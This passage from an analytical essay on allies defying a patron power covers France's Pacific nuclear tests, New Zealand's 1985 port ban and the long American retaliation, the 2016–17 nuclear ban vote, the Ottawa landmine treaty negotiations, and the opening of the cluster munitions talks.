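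*Word Made Law*, a law journal comment on the Court's judgments, points out that the judges chose not to confront whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. Australia and New Zealand did not get a general rule against atmospheric testing, but the judgments turned France's policy of ending its atmospheric tests into a legal obligation that also bound later presidents.

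It is much less clear that the protests caused the policy. In its June announcement, France attributed the change to "the stage reached" in its nuclear programme. It had already tested underground in Algeria, and it held its first underground test in the Pacific in June 1975. Preparing deep shafts in a coral atoll takes a long time, so the work had probably begun well before Giscard took office in May 1974. The protests may have persuaded French officials to start that work sooner. They may also have persuaded Giscard to announce the change so plainly, which gave the Court something to enforce. But France gave up atmospheric tests only when it had another way to test, much as the United States had in 1963.

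Refusing to supply France was less effective. Australia stopped selling it uranium in 1983 because of the underground tests, then resumed sales in 1986 while the tests continued. France could buy uranium elsewhere, so the ban cost Australia revenue and hardly affected the French programme.

### The last French series, 1995–96

François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear testing in April 1992. On 13 June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more underground tests between September and May 1996. He said that France needed the data to maintain its weapons by computer simulation, that these tests would be its last, and that it would then sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

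Shoppers in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and parts of Europe boycotted French wine and other goods. The Australian government excluded the French aircraft maker Dassault from a competition to supply training jets, and France recalled its ambassador from Canberra. The South Pacific Forum, a group of the region's governments, suspended its formal dialogue with France. New Zealand also returned to the World Court, as the 1974 judgment allowed it to do if the basis of the ruling changed. In September 1995 the Court rejected its request by twelve votes to three, because the French promise it had enforced in 1974 concerned tests in the atmosphere and the new tests were underground. An ally that hopes to hold a great power to its public statements should therefore examine their exact wording when they are made, while it may still be possible to get broader wording.

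The first explosion took place on 5 September 1995 and the sixth on 27 January 1996. Two days later Chirac announced the end of the series, two tests short of the plan. On 25 March France signed the protocols to the Treaty of Rarotonga, which had created a South Pacific nuclear-free zone in 1985. The protocols commit nuclear powers not to test in the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. The United States and Britain, which had declined to sign for about ten years, signed on the same day.

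The boycotts probably caused Chirac more political trouble than he expected and gave him some reason to finish quickly. But he had always presented the series as finite, and he said at the end that France now had what it needed. Australia and New Zealand also bought far too little from France to do much economic damage. The protests could plausibly have prevented at most the two tests that France did not carry out, and French scientists may not have needed those. The signature on the protocols was a real gain because it closed the gap that the Court had found in the 1974 promise, though France signed in the year it finished with the site.

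None of this put Australian or New Zealand security at risk, but France could hurt New Zealand through trade. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand jailed two of the agents, and France began to obstruct New Zealand's exports. The UN Secretary-General settled the dispute in 1986. New Zealand received an apology, seven million dollars and a French promise not to oppose its butter sales to the European Community. It handed over the two agents to serve three years on a French atoll, but both left early.

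### Why one destroyer mattered

The United States would not say whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, a policy known as "neither confirm nor deny". The official reasons were deterrence and protection against sabotage. Kristensen (2006), in *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy*, argues that the policy's real use was to get around political opposition to nuclear weapons in the ports the navy visited. Several allies banned nuclear weapons from their territory but welcomed American warships, and they could keep doing both as long as nobody said what was aboard.

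The policy only worked if the host government kept quiet as well. If a government announced that it had found no nuclear weapons on a ship, voters in the next port would want the same announcement, and a government that could not give it would in effect have confirmed that the ship carried them. The secrecy protected allied politicians. CSIS's *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand* adds that it can't have hidden much from the Soviet navy, because the specifications of American ships made it fairly easy to work out which ones carried nuclear weapons.

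David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's election in July 1984 on a promise to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The United States then asked for a visit by USS Buchanan, an ageing destroyer with conventional engines. It could fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets, and the Americans would not say whether it had any aboard. Kristensen says in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* that New Zealand asked for a less ambiguous ship and that the Americans refused, because a ship that obviously carried no nuclear weapons would not have tested whether New Zealand accepted their silence. "Near-uncertainty was not now enough for us," Lange recalled, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. His government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

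Accounts differ on what New Zealand had demanded. ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' recollections, describes a rule that ships must declare themselves free of nuclear weapons. Kristensen calls this a widespread misperception, since New Zealand only required its own government to judge whether a ship carried nuclear weapons and announce its conclusion. The law Parliament passed in 1987 works as Kristensen describes. The difference mattered little to Washington, because the public would have learned the answer either way.

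### What Washington cut and what it spared

Within days the United States ended its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand. Secretary of State George Shultz explained the plan to President Ronald Reagan in a memo on 21 February. The memo is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *ANZUS* file, named after the 1951 defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Washington had already cancelled one large exercise, four smaller exercises or meetings, and a visit by the Army's chief of staff. Shultz proposed to drop New Zealand from all exercises in 1985, postpone the annual meeting of the treaty's members, and not replace exchange officers when their tours ended. New Zealanders already on American training courses could finish them.

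Shultz admitted that these measures were unlikely to make New Zealand change its policy. He meant them mainly to discourage countries that mattered more militarily from copying the port ban, and to help governments such as Australia's that cooperated with Washington and faced anti-nuclear movements at home. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official whom Kristensen quotes, warned more bluntly that otherwise "one will run away and then the next".

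The same reasoning limited the punishment. Shultz ruled out economic sanctions and warned against "petulance", which might help Lange present the United States as a bully, upset Australia or provoke a backlash elsewhere. He also wanted New Zealand to be able to come back. In an interview that December, reported in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Paul Wolfowitz, the State Department official responsible for East Asia, repeated that there would be no formal economic sanctions. But he also said that New Zealand would lose "influence and access" in Washington on trade, according to *U.S. May End Treaty, New Zealand Is Warned*. That loss would have mattered to a lamb exporter facing a new American tariff, though it would have been impossible to measure.

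In October 1985 Reagan decided to keep the cuts in place and to stop treating New Zealand as a very close ally when it bought arms. The directive, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985), kept the security guarantee under review and tied further action to the ban becoming law. Washington had held back its last and heaviest penalty, suspending its obligations to defend New Zealand, as a threat. It formally suspended them in August 1986, but New Zealand still passed the law the following June.

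Lange complained early on that the cuts threatened New Zealand's ability to patrol the South Pacific, according to Time's *Diplomacy*. The loss was serious, but New Zealand stayed in the signals-intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and opened a new listening station at Waihopai in 1989. It also kept its alliance with Australia.

Shultz had hoped the cuts would turn New Zealand's voters against the ban, but they re-elected Lange in 1987. The opposition National Party accepted the ban in 1990, shortly before it won power.

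### A long repair

Relations improved slowly, even though the cause of the quarrel soon disappeared. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that American surface ships and attack submarines would stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use in battle. Britain did much the same, and by December New Zealand had agreed that British warships had no reason to stay away, according to Hansard (1991). American warships stayed away because the United States still would not say whether individual ships carried nuclear weapons.

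In March 1995 a State Department official, Sandra O'Leary, told a Senate subcommittee that a visit by New Zealand's Prime Minister offered "a new beginning", according to *Sandra O'Leary Lauds Improving Ties to New Zealand* (1995). But relations only really began to improve in the early 2000s, when New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan. In 2012 Leon Panetta became the first American defence secretary to visit in 30 years and eased the limits on New Zealand ships at American bases. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2014) dates near-complete normalisation to June 2014, when a New Zealand naval ship docked at the American base in Hawaii. An American warship, USS Sampson, visited New Zealand in November 2016, more than 31 years after Lange refused the Buchanan.

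New Zealand kept its law throughout. When USS Blue Ridge came to Wellington in May 2025, the American embassy's request gave the ship's dimensions and the dates of the visit. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *OIA 30165 US Naval ship visit May 2025* (2025) explains that officials did not have to ask whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and that they made their own assessment from several sources. New Zealand had proposed roughly this procedure in 1985.

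The American rule has not changed either. Decades later Shultz, by then a campaigner against nuclear weapons, still told the NZ Herald that visits were impossible unless New Zealand accepted the rule. A 2006 navy instruction, which Kristensen reproduces, forbids personnel to reveal whether any specific ship carries nuclear weapons, but it also states the general policy that surface ships and attack submarines do not carry them. The visits therefore became possible because the United States had removed the weapons and was increasingly interested in partners in the Pacific.

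New Zealand can claim very little credit for the removal. Bush announced it as the Soviet Union was falling apart, and he wanted Moscow to withdraw its own tactical weapons. Arguments over port visits in several countries had made the weapons a diplomatic nuisance, which perhaps made them easier to give up. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, judge it increasingly likely that nuclear cruise missiles will return to the fleet. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*, cite a navy target of 2034 for having them in service and plans to deploy them on Virginia-class submarines, some of which will be based in Western Australia on rotation. If the missiles return, allies will again have to decide whether to ask if visiting vessels carry nuclear weapons.

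### Allies with quieter bans

Denmark and Norway also refused to have nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime, but Washington did not expel them from any alliance, because their bans did not keep the weapons out. According to The Press' *N.Z., Danish nuclear policies differ*, Denmark never required its prime minister to judge whether each ship carried nuclear weapons, so its policy never challenged the American refusal to say. Scappatura and Tanter report that Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, wrote of "tacit understandings" that let nuclear-armed ships and aircraft into Norway, Denmark and Japan while those countries publicly maintained a ban.

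In April 1988 the Danish parliament voted to remind the captain of every visiting warship of Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons. Although the captains would not have had to answer, US Secretary of State George Shultz issued a statement of deep concern, at the Danish government's own request, and the Prime Minister called an election over the issue. The new government sent foreign embassies a general note about the ban and left the word "nuclear" out of the clearance for each ship. Within months, American destroyers capable of carrying nuclear weapons were back in Danish ports.

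Kristensen concludes that punishing New Zealand failed as a deterrent, because the controversy spread to Denmark and in 1990 Sweden's governing party decided to enforce its own ban. This verdict on Shultz's policy seems too harsh. Sweden was not an American ally, Denmark settled for wording that Washington could accept, and no NATO member adopted a procedure like New Zealand's.

Australia won a larger concession than any of them by making a narrower request. In the early 1980s Malcolm Fraser's government insisted that American B-52 bombers flying through northern Australia be unarmed. Washington assured it privately that they were and then, at Australia's request, said so in public. Scappatura and Tanter call this a globally unique exception to the American policy. It covered one type of aircraft on training flights that did not need weapons, so Washington gave up nothing operationally, and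 the request came from a government that plainly supported the alliance. Australia was just as careful when it helped draft the Treaty of Rarotonga. The text bans the stationing of nuclear weapons but leaves "visits" and "transits" undefined, which kept Australia's ports and airfields open to American forces. By the 2020s Australia had stopped insisting that the bombers be unarmed.

### The vote on a nuclear ban, 2016–17

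In October 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa asked the UN General Assembly to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. This time Washington pressed its allies before any of them had refused it anything. On 17 October its mission to NATO circulated an unsigned paper urging members and partners to vote against the resolution, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away if talks began anyway. The paper described the effort as "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's policy on deterrence (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*).

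The paper leaked. ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016), from the main campaign for the treaty, pointed out that the paper contradicted what American diplomats said in public. They said a ban without the nuclear powers would be meaningless, while the paper warned allies of clear military consequences. ICAN was right that Washington took the ban seriously, since it would not have lobbied 27 governments against a measure it considered meaningless. The Americans were probably worried about the effect on allies that host nuclear weapons or plan for their use, whose voters might hold them to a ban.

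On 27 October the Assembly's disarmament committee passed the resolution by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Nearly every American treaty ally in Europe and Asia voted no. The Netherlands was the only exception in NATO. It abstained after its parliament told the government to vote yes and Washington told it to vote no, as DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016) reported. The Government of the Netherlands explained in its *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties over resolutie onderhandelingen* (2016) that it supported a ban that was verifiable, respected the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty and had the support of nuclear powers. It also promised that any ban would be compatible with its duties to NATO. Since no nuclear-armed NATO member supported the idea, those conditions ruled out any treaty that was likely to emerge.

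The Netherlands was nevertheless the only one of NATO's 29 members to attend the negotiations in 2017. According to Chatham House's *NATO's concerns about TPNW* (2021), it attended partly because of a parliamentary motion of April 2016, and partly because it was chairing a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting in 2017 and wanted to follow every disarmament process. In July, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands asked for a recorded vote and cast the only vote against, citing its NATO obligations and the treaty's weak verification.

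The Dutch government satisfied its parliament by taking part and its allies by voting no, but it changed neither the treaty nor the American position. There is no sign that Washington punished it for abstaining or attending, which suggests that an ally can depart somewhat from its patron's instructions if it sides with the patron in the final decision.

Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. A few weeks later, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned Sweden that signing could damage defence cooperation. Sweden did not sign. Norway, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, but none of them joined.

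Campaigners argue that a NATO member could legally join the treaty. *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), by the Dutch peace group PAX, argues that a ban would not stop a country from taking part in alliances or joint operations. Chatham House accepts that lawyers disagree about parts of this, but thinks the political consequences matter more. Other members could retaliate on issues unrelated to nuclear weapons. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, issued a joint statement against the treaty on the day it opened for signature, so any member that signed would be contradicting a position it had agreed to.

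### Reckoning the price

The military value of what an ally refuses is a poor guide to how its patron will react. According to The Press' *U.S. takes stronger line on A.N.Z.U.S* (1985), Pentagon officials told reporters that year that warship visits to New Zealand were militarily unimportant but crucial as a symbol of allied unity. The refusal was dangerous to Washington because other allies could easily copy it. A government planning a refusal should therefore consider how the patron would be affected if five other allies did the same, since the patron's officials will certainly consider this too.

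An ally considering refusal should also weigh how easily its patron can punish it as a warning to others. New Zealand was far from the Soviet Union and hosted few American forces, and Washington could exercise with Australia instead. In Snyder's terms, the United States had little indirect dependence on it. New Zealand's distance also made the loss of the American security guarantee easier to bear, since nobody was about to invade. Washington would have found it much harder to drop Denmark or Norway, but they had more to fear from losing its protection. This makes refusal hard to use as leverage, because the allies a patron most needs tend to be near its enemies and are usually the least willing to risk a quarrel.

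Governments are most likely to underestimate how long an ally's penalties will last. The American restrictions on New Zealand lasted more than 25 years, outlasting both the Cold War and the weapons in dispute. New Zealand had put its policy into law, which made the ban very hard for a later government to trade away but also prolonged the restrictions. An ally should work out which forms of cooperation it could replace for that long. New Zealand could replace some exercises with Australian ones. A country that relied on American AI models would have to work out whether it could replace them if it lost access.

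Finally, the ally needs to be clear about whether it is trying to keep something off its own territory or to change what the patron does everywhere. New Zealand achieved the first completely, without American consent. But the destroyer it turned away sailed to Sydney the following month, carrying the same rockets under an unchanged weapons policy.

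## Writing the landmine ban without the United States

In 1996 Canada set out to ban landmines worldwide, with or without the signature of the United States, which still used them. This was a broader goal than New Zealand's, which had been to keep a weapon off its own territory. Fourteen months later, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, after a series of meetings that diplomats call the Ottawa Process.

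An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or comes near it. It can cost as little as five dollars and stay live for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s the US State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, according to a paper for the Institute for Policy Studies by Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the American campaign for a ban. The United States also had "smart" mines, which destroy themselves after a set time. It blamed the harm to civilians on the older "dumb" mines and wanted any early ban to exempt some of the smart ones.

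### Leaving the consensus talks

A 1980 convention already put weak limits on mines. Its members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen those limits, but they decided by consensus, so any member could block a change. Burkhalter says that India, China and other opponents of a ban used this rule to weaken the text. The version members finished on 3 May 1996 barely restricted smart mines, although more than 40 states already supported a total ban.

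Kirkey reports in *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process* that eight governments (Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland) began meeting in January 1996, while the official talks were still going on. They met with the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that grew to more than 1,000 private groups. When the official talks ended, Canada invited states that favoured a ban to meet in Ottawa in October.

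In 1994, President Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of landmines. Under his May 1996 policy, the United States would give up dumb mines by 1999, except for more than a million reserved for Korea, and keep smart mines until there was an alternative or an international ban. American officials met the Canadians several times that summer. One of the Americans told Kirkey that Washington wanted any declaration from Ottawa to be non-binding and considered a deadline "wholly artificial".

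Fifty states, including the United States, took part in the Ottawa meeting. On 5 October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that the invitation surprised the governments in the room. Maslen and Herby were both on the Red Cross delegation at the final negotiations. The campaigners, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General backed Axworthy immediately. His deadline made it easy for journalists and voters to ask any government whether it would sign in December 1997.

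### A text without a veto

Austria circulated a draft within weeks and revised it after meetings in Vienna and Bonn. This meant that a state that disliked a clause had to persuade others to ask for a change, whereas in consensus talks it could withhold its agreement. The core group had also grown to include the Netherlands, the Philippines and South Africa, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, so it no longer looked like a group of northern countries.

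The campaigners wrote their own draft treaty, and Austria used parts of it in its text. They and the Red Cross cared most about the word "primarily". The 1996 rules covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a government could claim that a mine had some other main purpose. Britain had reclassified one of its models as a "runway denial mine", according to Wurst, in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Austria removed "primarily" from its second draft. The Pentagon objected that the new definition covered 35 weapon systems, including some that had nothing to do with landmines.

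Maslen and Herby describe a useful division of labour between the campaigners, who could criticise governments by name, and the Red Cross, which stayed neutral and could talk to armies. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) put a campaigner on their delegation to the final conference.

Ninety-seven states signed a declaration in Brussels in June 1997 that committed them to a comprehensive ban and to signing it that year. Norway, which was to host the final negotiations in Oslo, let only states that supported the declaration vote, though others could attend as observers. If the voting states could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would decide. The voters had therefore already promised a ban, and anyone who wanted to weaken the Austrian draft needed two-thirds of them. The conference never voted. Its chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged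 what the majority wanted and moved on.

At first, several American allies joined Washington in pressing for talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. They included Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia early in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association. The conference's 61 members included Russia and China, but it too worked by consensus. In June its members agreed only to appoint an Australian ambassador to consult on whether to negotiate, and they could do that only after the Syrian delegate left the room. The deadlock helped Canada because allies could no longer plausibly put off a decision by saying they were waiting for the conference. Britain changed its position the most, with its new Labour government suspending the use of mines in May. Thirteen of NATO's 16 members signed the Brussels declaration.

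### What Washington asked for at Oslo

On 18 August the United States announced that it would take part after all. Major allies and American supporters of a ban had been pressing it to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Join Talks to End Use of Land Mines*. The conference opened on 1 September with 90 full participants and 32 observers. Burkhalter lists five American demands and says that the United States insisted on all of them as conditions for signing.

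The best-known US demand was an exception for Korea. US negotiators worded it to cover any forces supporting a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, which in practice meant Korea. Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, only 27 miles from Seoul. The Pentagon wanted mines to slow an invasion until reinforcements came, and Clinton said that no civilians lived in the areas already mined. But fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf and former commanders in Korea, had written in 1996 that anti-personnel mines were not essential.

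Washington also demanded an exemption for "mixed" systems such as Gator, a canister that scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines on foot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997) says that these mines destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and that only one of 32,000 anti-personnel mines tested missed its set time, by an hour. Washington also thought the draft unfair because it allowed other countries' anti-tank mines to have anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine.

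The Americans had a point that their own mines were probably less dangerous to civilians than a permanent anti-tank mine with a sensitive anti-handling device. But their solution was to count an anti-personnel mine as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. Nobody could say what "near" meant, and any army could have used the same wording for much cruder weapons. According to Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997), one negotiator compared the proposal to painting the word "dog" on a cow.

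Washington also wanted members to be able to defer parts of the treaty for nine years, which would have given the Pentagon until 2006 to develop alternatives. According to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, Washington would instead have accepted a rule delaying the whole treaty until most producers and users had ratified it.

The withdrawal clause mattered because American commanders expected to need mines in a Korean war. The Austrian draft required a year's notice and did not release a country that was still fighting when the year ended. Clinton wanted a victim of aggression to be able to leave after six months, according to Salon (1997). The final text cut the notice to six months but still bound a country at war until the war ended.

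Finally, the Americans wanted members to be able to sign with reservations, which are formal statements that a state does not accept particular clauses. This would have let the United States claim an exception it had failed to negotiate. The draft had prohibited reservations from the start, and the conference kept the prohibition. It also rejected a smaller American proposal to exempt mines on a member's territory that the member did not own, which would have covered American stocks in allied countries.

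America's allies did not vote, but it was fairly clear that they were divided over its demands. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of them. Japan wanted a grace period. Britain helped the United States oppose a preamble implying that mines are inherently indiscriminate, but they failed. Norway and Canada wanted the United States to join but had promised a ban without exceptions. Much of the firmest opposition to the demands came from African countries, which made up about a third of the participants and included some of the most heavily mined countries, such as Angola and Mozambique. There were enough of them to deny any concession a two-thirds majority.

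### Clinton's calls to Chrétien

On 11 September Jean Chrétien, the Canadian Prime Minister, telephoned Clinton to say that the following week was the last chance to change the text. The Independent's *Chretien in plea to US over landmines ban* (1997) describes the call as a plea to drop the American objections. That weekend Washington dropped its demand for a permanent exception for Korea and offered to sign if it got the nine-year delay and its other main conditions. The concession was smaller than it seemed, because the treaty would then have allowed ten more years to clear existing minefields. American mines could therefore have stayed in Korea for 19 years, according to Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines*.

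On 16 September the Americans asked the conference to wait 24 hours, and nobody objected. Clinton had also telephoned Chrétien and Nelson Mandela, the South African President, to seek a compromise. Velin reports a late-night call in which Chrétien and Clinton discussed dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The campaigners and the strictest governments denounced the idea. Clinton seems to have been asking the ban's main sponsor to help win support for the deferral, but Chrétien could not have secured it, because the rules that denied the United States a veto also prevented Canada from settling the matter privately with its ally.

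The next day the chief American delegate, Eric Newsom, told the conference that the effort had failed. Within minutes the conference approved the treaty by acclamation, according to Cornwell (1997), in *War*. Delegates had argued that a concession to one country would lead to concessions to all. The nine-year delay shows why they worried, since any member could have used it, including governments fighting civil wars.

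Chrétien kept trying. When Clinton telephoned him in Moscow on 20 October about the coming climate talks, Chrétien said he had been pressing President Boris Yeltsin on mines, and Clinton said he would work on the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, according to the White House's *Telcon with Canadian Prime Minister Chretien* (1997). Two days later, the White House record shows, Clinton told him that the remaining obstacles were Korea and the definition of anti-tank mines. Chrétien suggested that the treaty already dealt with the Korean problem by giving members ten years to clear minefields, with the option to ask for more time. Clinton replied that his own officials read the treaty differently. They were right, because the clearance period applied to mines already in the ground. The Pentagon also wanted to scatter new ones in front of an advancing army, which the treaty prohibited as soon as a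 state was bound by it.

### A strong text or a wide membership

In Geneva that July, Ralph Earle, a senior American arms control official, had argued for a treaty with wide membership. More than half the members of the Conference on Disarmament had stayed out of the Brussels declaration. He said that they accounted for at least half of the world's population and at least half of past mine activity worldwide, and that the only way to stop irresponsible use was to bind the countries that might export mines. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, said that a treaty without the major producers would be "senseless". Australia worried that a partial solution would become permanent. Even after Oslo, a British diplomat told reporters that an American signature would have made the treaty stronger.

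Supporters of a strict text replied that earlier bans had begun without the great powers. The Red Cross pointed out that most states had observed the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, even though two major powers had voted against it. Wurst noted that China and France had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than two decades after it opened for signature. Axworthy said the countries at Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, and that the treaty set a new standard because it had no exceptions. Selebi expected the United States to join within a few years, but it never has.

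Earle was right that the treaty would miss the biggest stockpiles, but that did not mean the conference should have accepted the American package. Delegates at Oslo told Velin that Russia and China would not sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and that weakening the text to satisfy Washington would not be enough to bring them in. The concessions would have added one important signature, but they would also have let every member postpone parts of the ban for nine years and leave it soon after being attacked, making it least reliable in wartime.

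A bargain with fewer concessions to the United States was probably not available either. Clinton said the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had changed their position three times to make agreement possible. According to a press review by RFE/RL, the offer of a nine-year delay had already strained the chiefs' relations with the White House. Time judged that the Senate would never approve the treaty if the top commanders opposed it. If Oslo had granted only the delay, as Chrétien and Clinton had discussed, it might have weakened the treaty to gain a U.S. signature, only for the Senate to refuse ratification.

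Although Burkhalter wanted the strict text, Burkhalter wrote in 2000 that the American refusal gave "comfort and cover" to other holdouts, and cited the thousands of mines that Russia had laid in Chechnya that spring. Russia would very likely have laid them anyway, but criticising Russia would have been easier if the United States had joined the treaty.

### Why it worked for landmines

Mines were useful to armies but seldom decisive. In 1996, 55 current or former officers from 19 countries endorsed a Red Cross study that found the military value of mines questionable. Even the Pentagon was ready to give up dumb mines almost everywhere. Defence ministries in allied countries could therefore lose the argument over a ban without expecting it to lead to defeat in war. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, disagreed and refused to sign.

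The harm was also easy to see. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) argues that campaigners turned mines from an obscure military subject into a humanitarian one by publicising casualty figures and, above all, the victims. Diana, Princess of Wales, had taken up the cause, and her death on 31 August 1997, the day before the Oslo conference opened, brought it enormous attention. But 97 governments had signed the Brussels declaration two months earlier, so her death can't explain most of the support.

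The states writing the ban also had mines to give up. More than 100 governments held an estimated 100 to 200 million anti-personnel mines, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998). A treaty among willing states would empty many arsenals and clear many minefields even if the United States never changed its policy, and it would shrink the market for countries that still exported mines.

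Canada suffered very little for defying the United States. In November 1997 Clinton stood beside Chrétien in Vancouver and praised Canada for "a remarkable and an important thing", according to a transcript published by the U.S. Department of State. The United States had treated New Zealand very differently for turning away one destroyer. Canada fared better partly because Clinton shared the aim of a ban, which also had powerful supporters in Congress. In June, 164 House members had urged him to join the process. More importantly, the treaty left American bases, ships and exercises in place.

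The ban raised awkward questions about American mines stored in allied countries or passing through them. The United States discussed these questions in 1998 with Germany, Norway, Britain, Italy, Spain, Greece and Japan. When Canada ratified the treaty, it stated that its soldiers would not break the ban on assisting prohibited acts by joining a UN operation alongside a country that used mines. The allies dealt with interoperability mostly after agreeing on the treaty, but ten years later it became a central issue in the negotiations on cluster munitions.

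### How such a process fails

A group of willing states can fail by attracting governments that never intend to be bound. Attendance is poor evidence of intent because it commits a government to almost nothing. The Brussels meeting drew more than 150 states, but a third or more of them did not sign its declaration. Changes in domestic policy before a treaty exists are better evidence. Belgium banned mines by law in March 1995, and by the summer of 1997 about 30 countries had banned or suspended their use, according to the campaign's figures. If few participants have changed their own policy months before a process's deadline, its organisers should expect reservations, long transition periods or absences at the signing.

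The patron can also draw its allies into another forum where it has a veto. This nearly happened in early 1997, when five important allies favoured the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and it might have worked if the conference had agreed to begin negotiations. An organiser should worry when allies start saying that the two tracks complement each other and asking to delay the faster one. France and Germany wanted the treaty to mention the Geneva conference. The final preamble mentions it only in a list of forums for promoting the ban, so no member can cite the mention as a reason to delay.

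A treaty's sponsor may also make concessions late in the negotiations. The United States approached Canada because Canada had put its reputation behind the treaty and had more reason than Angola to please Washington. Private calls between leaders are one sign that a sponsor may concede. Another is an exception that is dropped and then returns as a transition period, as the Korean exception did in the last week. The African states helped protect against such concessions because they cared about the result and owed Washington less, and a process led only by American allies would have lacked that protection.

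The most basic failure is a strict treaty that requires almost nothing of its signatories. Organisers can check for this at the first meeting by counting how many participants would have to destroy a weapon, close a factory or cancel an order. The landmine ban passed this test easily, but none of the 122 states that voted for the nuclear ban in 2017 had a nuclear weapon to give up.

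## Trading exceptions for allied signatures: the cluster munitions ban

Members of the landmine treaty had to work out for themselves how to fight alongside an American army that still had mines. Ten years later, many of the same governments set out to ban cluster munitions, and this time America's allies wanted rules for such joint operations written into the treaty before they would sign. The result was Article 21, which lets members join military operations with countries that may use the banned weapon.

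A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to go off and lie on the ground like landmines. Israel fired cluster munitions into Lebanon in summer 2006 and left perhaps a million unexploded submunitions there, according to Arms Control Today's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*. Later that year, Russia, the United States and others refused to speed up work on the problem in the consensus talks that had already failed on landmines, so Norway started separate talks.

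These talks became the Oslo Process. In February 2007, 46 governments agreed in Oslo to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes two camps that formed over the following year. The "like-minded" states, mostly American allies, wanted to keep some of their newer weapons and protect their military ties with Washington. The "teetotallers", mostly developing countries, wanted a ban without exceptions. The United States did not attend, even as an observer.

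### An officer in a coalition headquarters

The draft treaty forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty banned. Suppose a British officer is working in the headquarters of an American-led coalition when troops under fire call for air support. The officer confirms the target and sends the nearest aircraft, which is American and carries cluster bombs among other weapons. If the pilot chooses to drop the cluster bombs, the officer may have assisted in using them, and could face prosecution at home for ordinary staff work.

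Similar wording had been in weapons treaties since 1968. In *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance*, a memorandum written for delegates by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Corsi and Rogers (2008) argued that the new treaty needed no special clause. Members of the landmine treaty had handled the same problem by publishing statements of what they would and would not do. Britain's strict 2003 statement barred its forces from planning the use of mines with others, asking an ally to use them, or guarding or transporting them.

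The allies replied that the United States was much more likely to use cluster munitions than mines. This was a fair point, and it may explain why Britain had found it easy to be strict about mines.

### Lobbying from outside the room

In April 2008 Richard Kidd, a State Department official, warned publicly that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". On 21 May, two days into the final negotiations in Dublin, his colleague Stephen Mull told reporters that the draft could stop American warships from delivering disaster relief, because most American units had cluster munitions in their inventory. Borrie says the claim puzzled even officials from other NATO countries.

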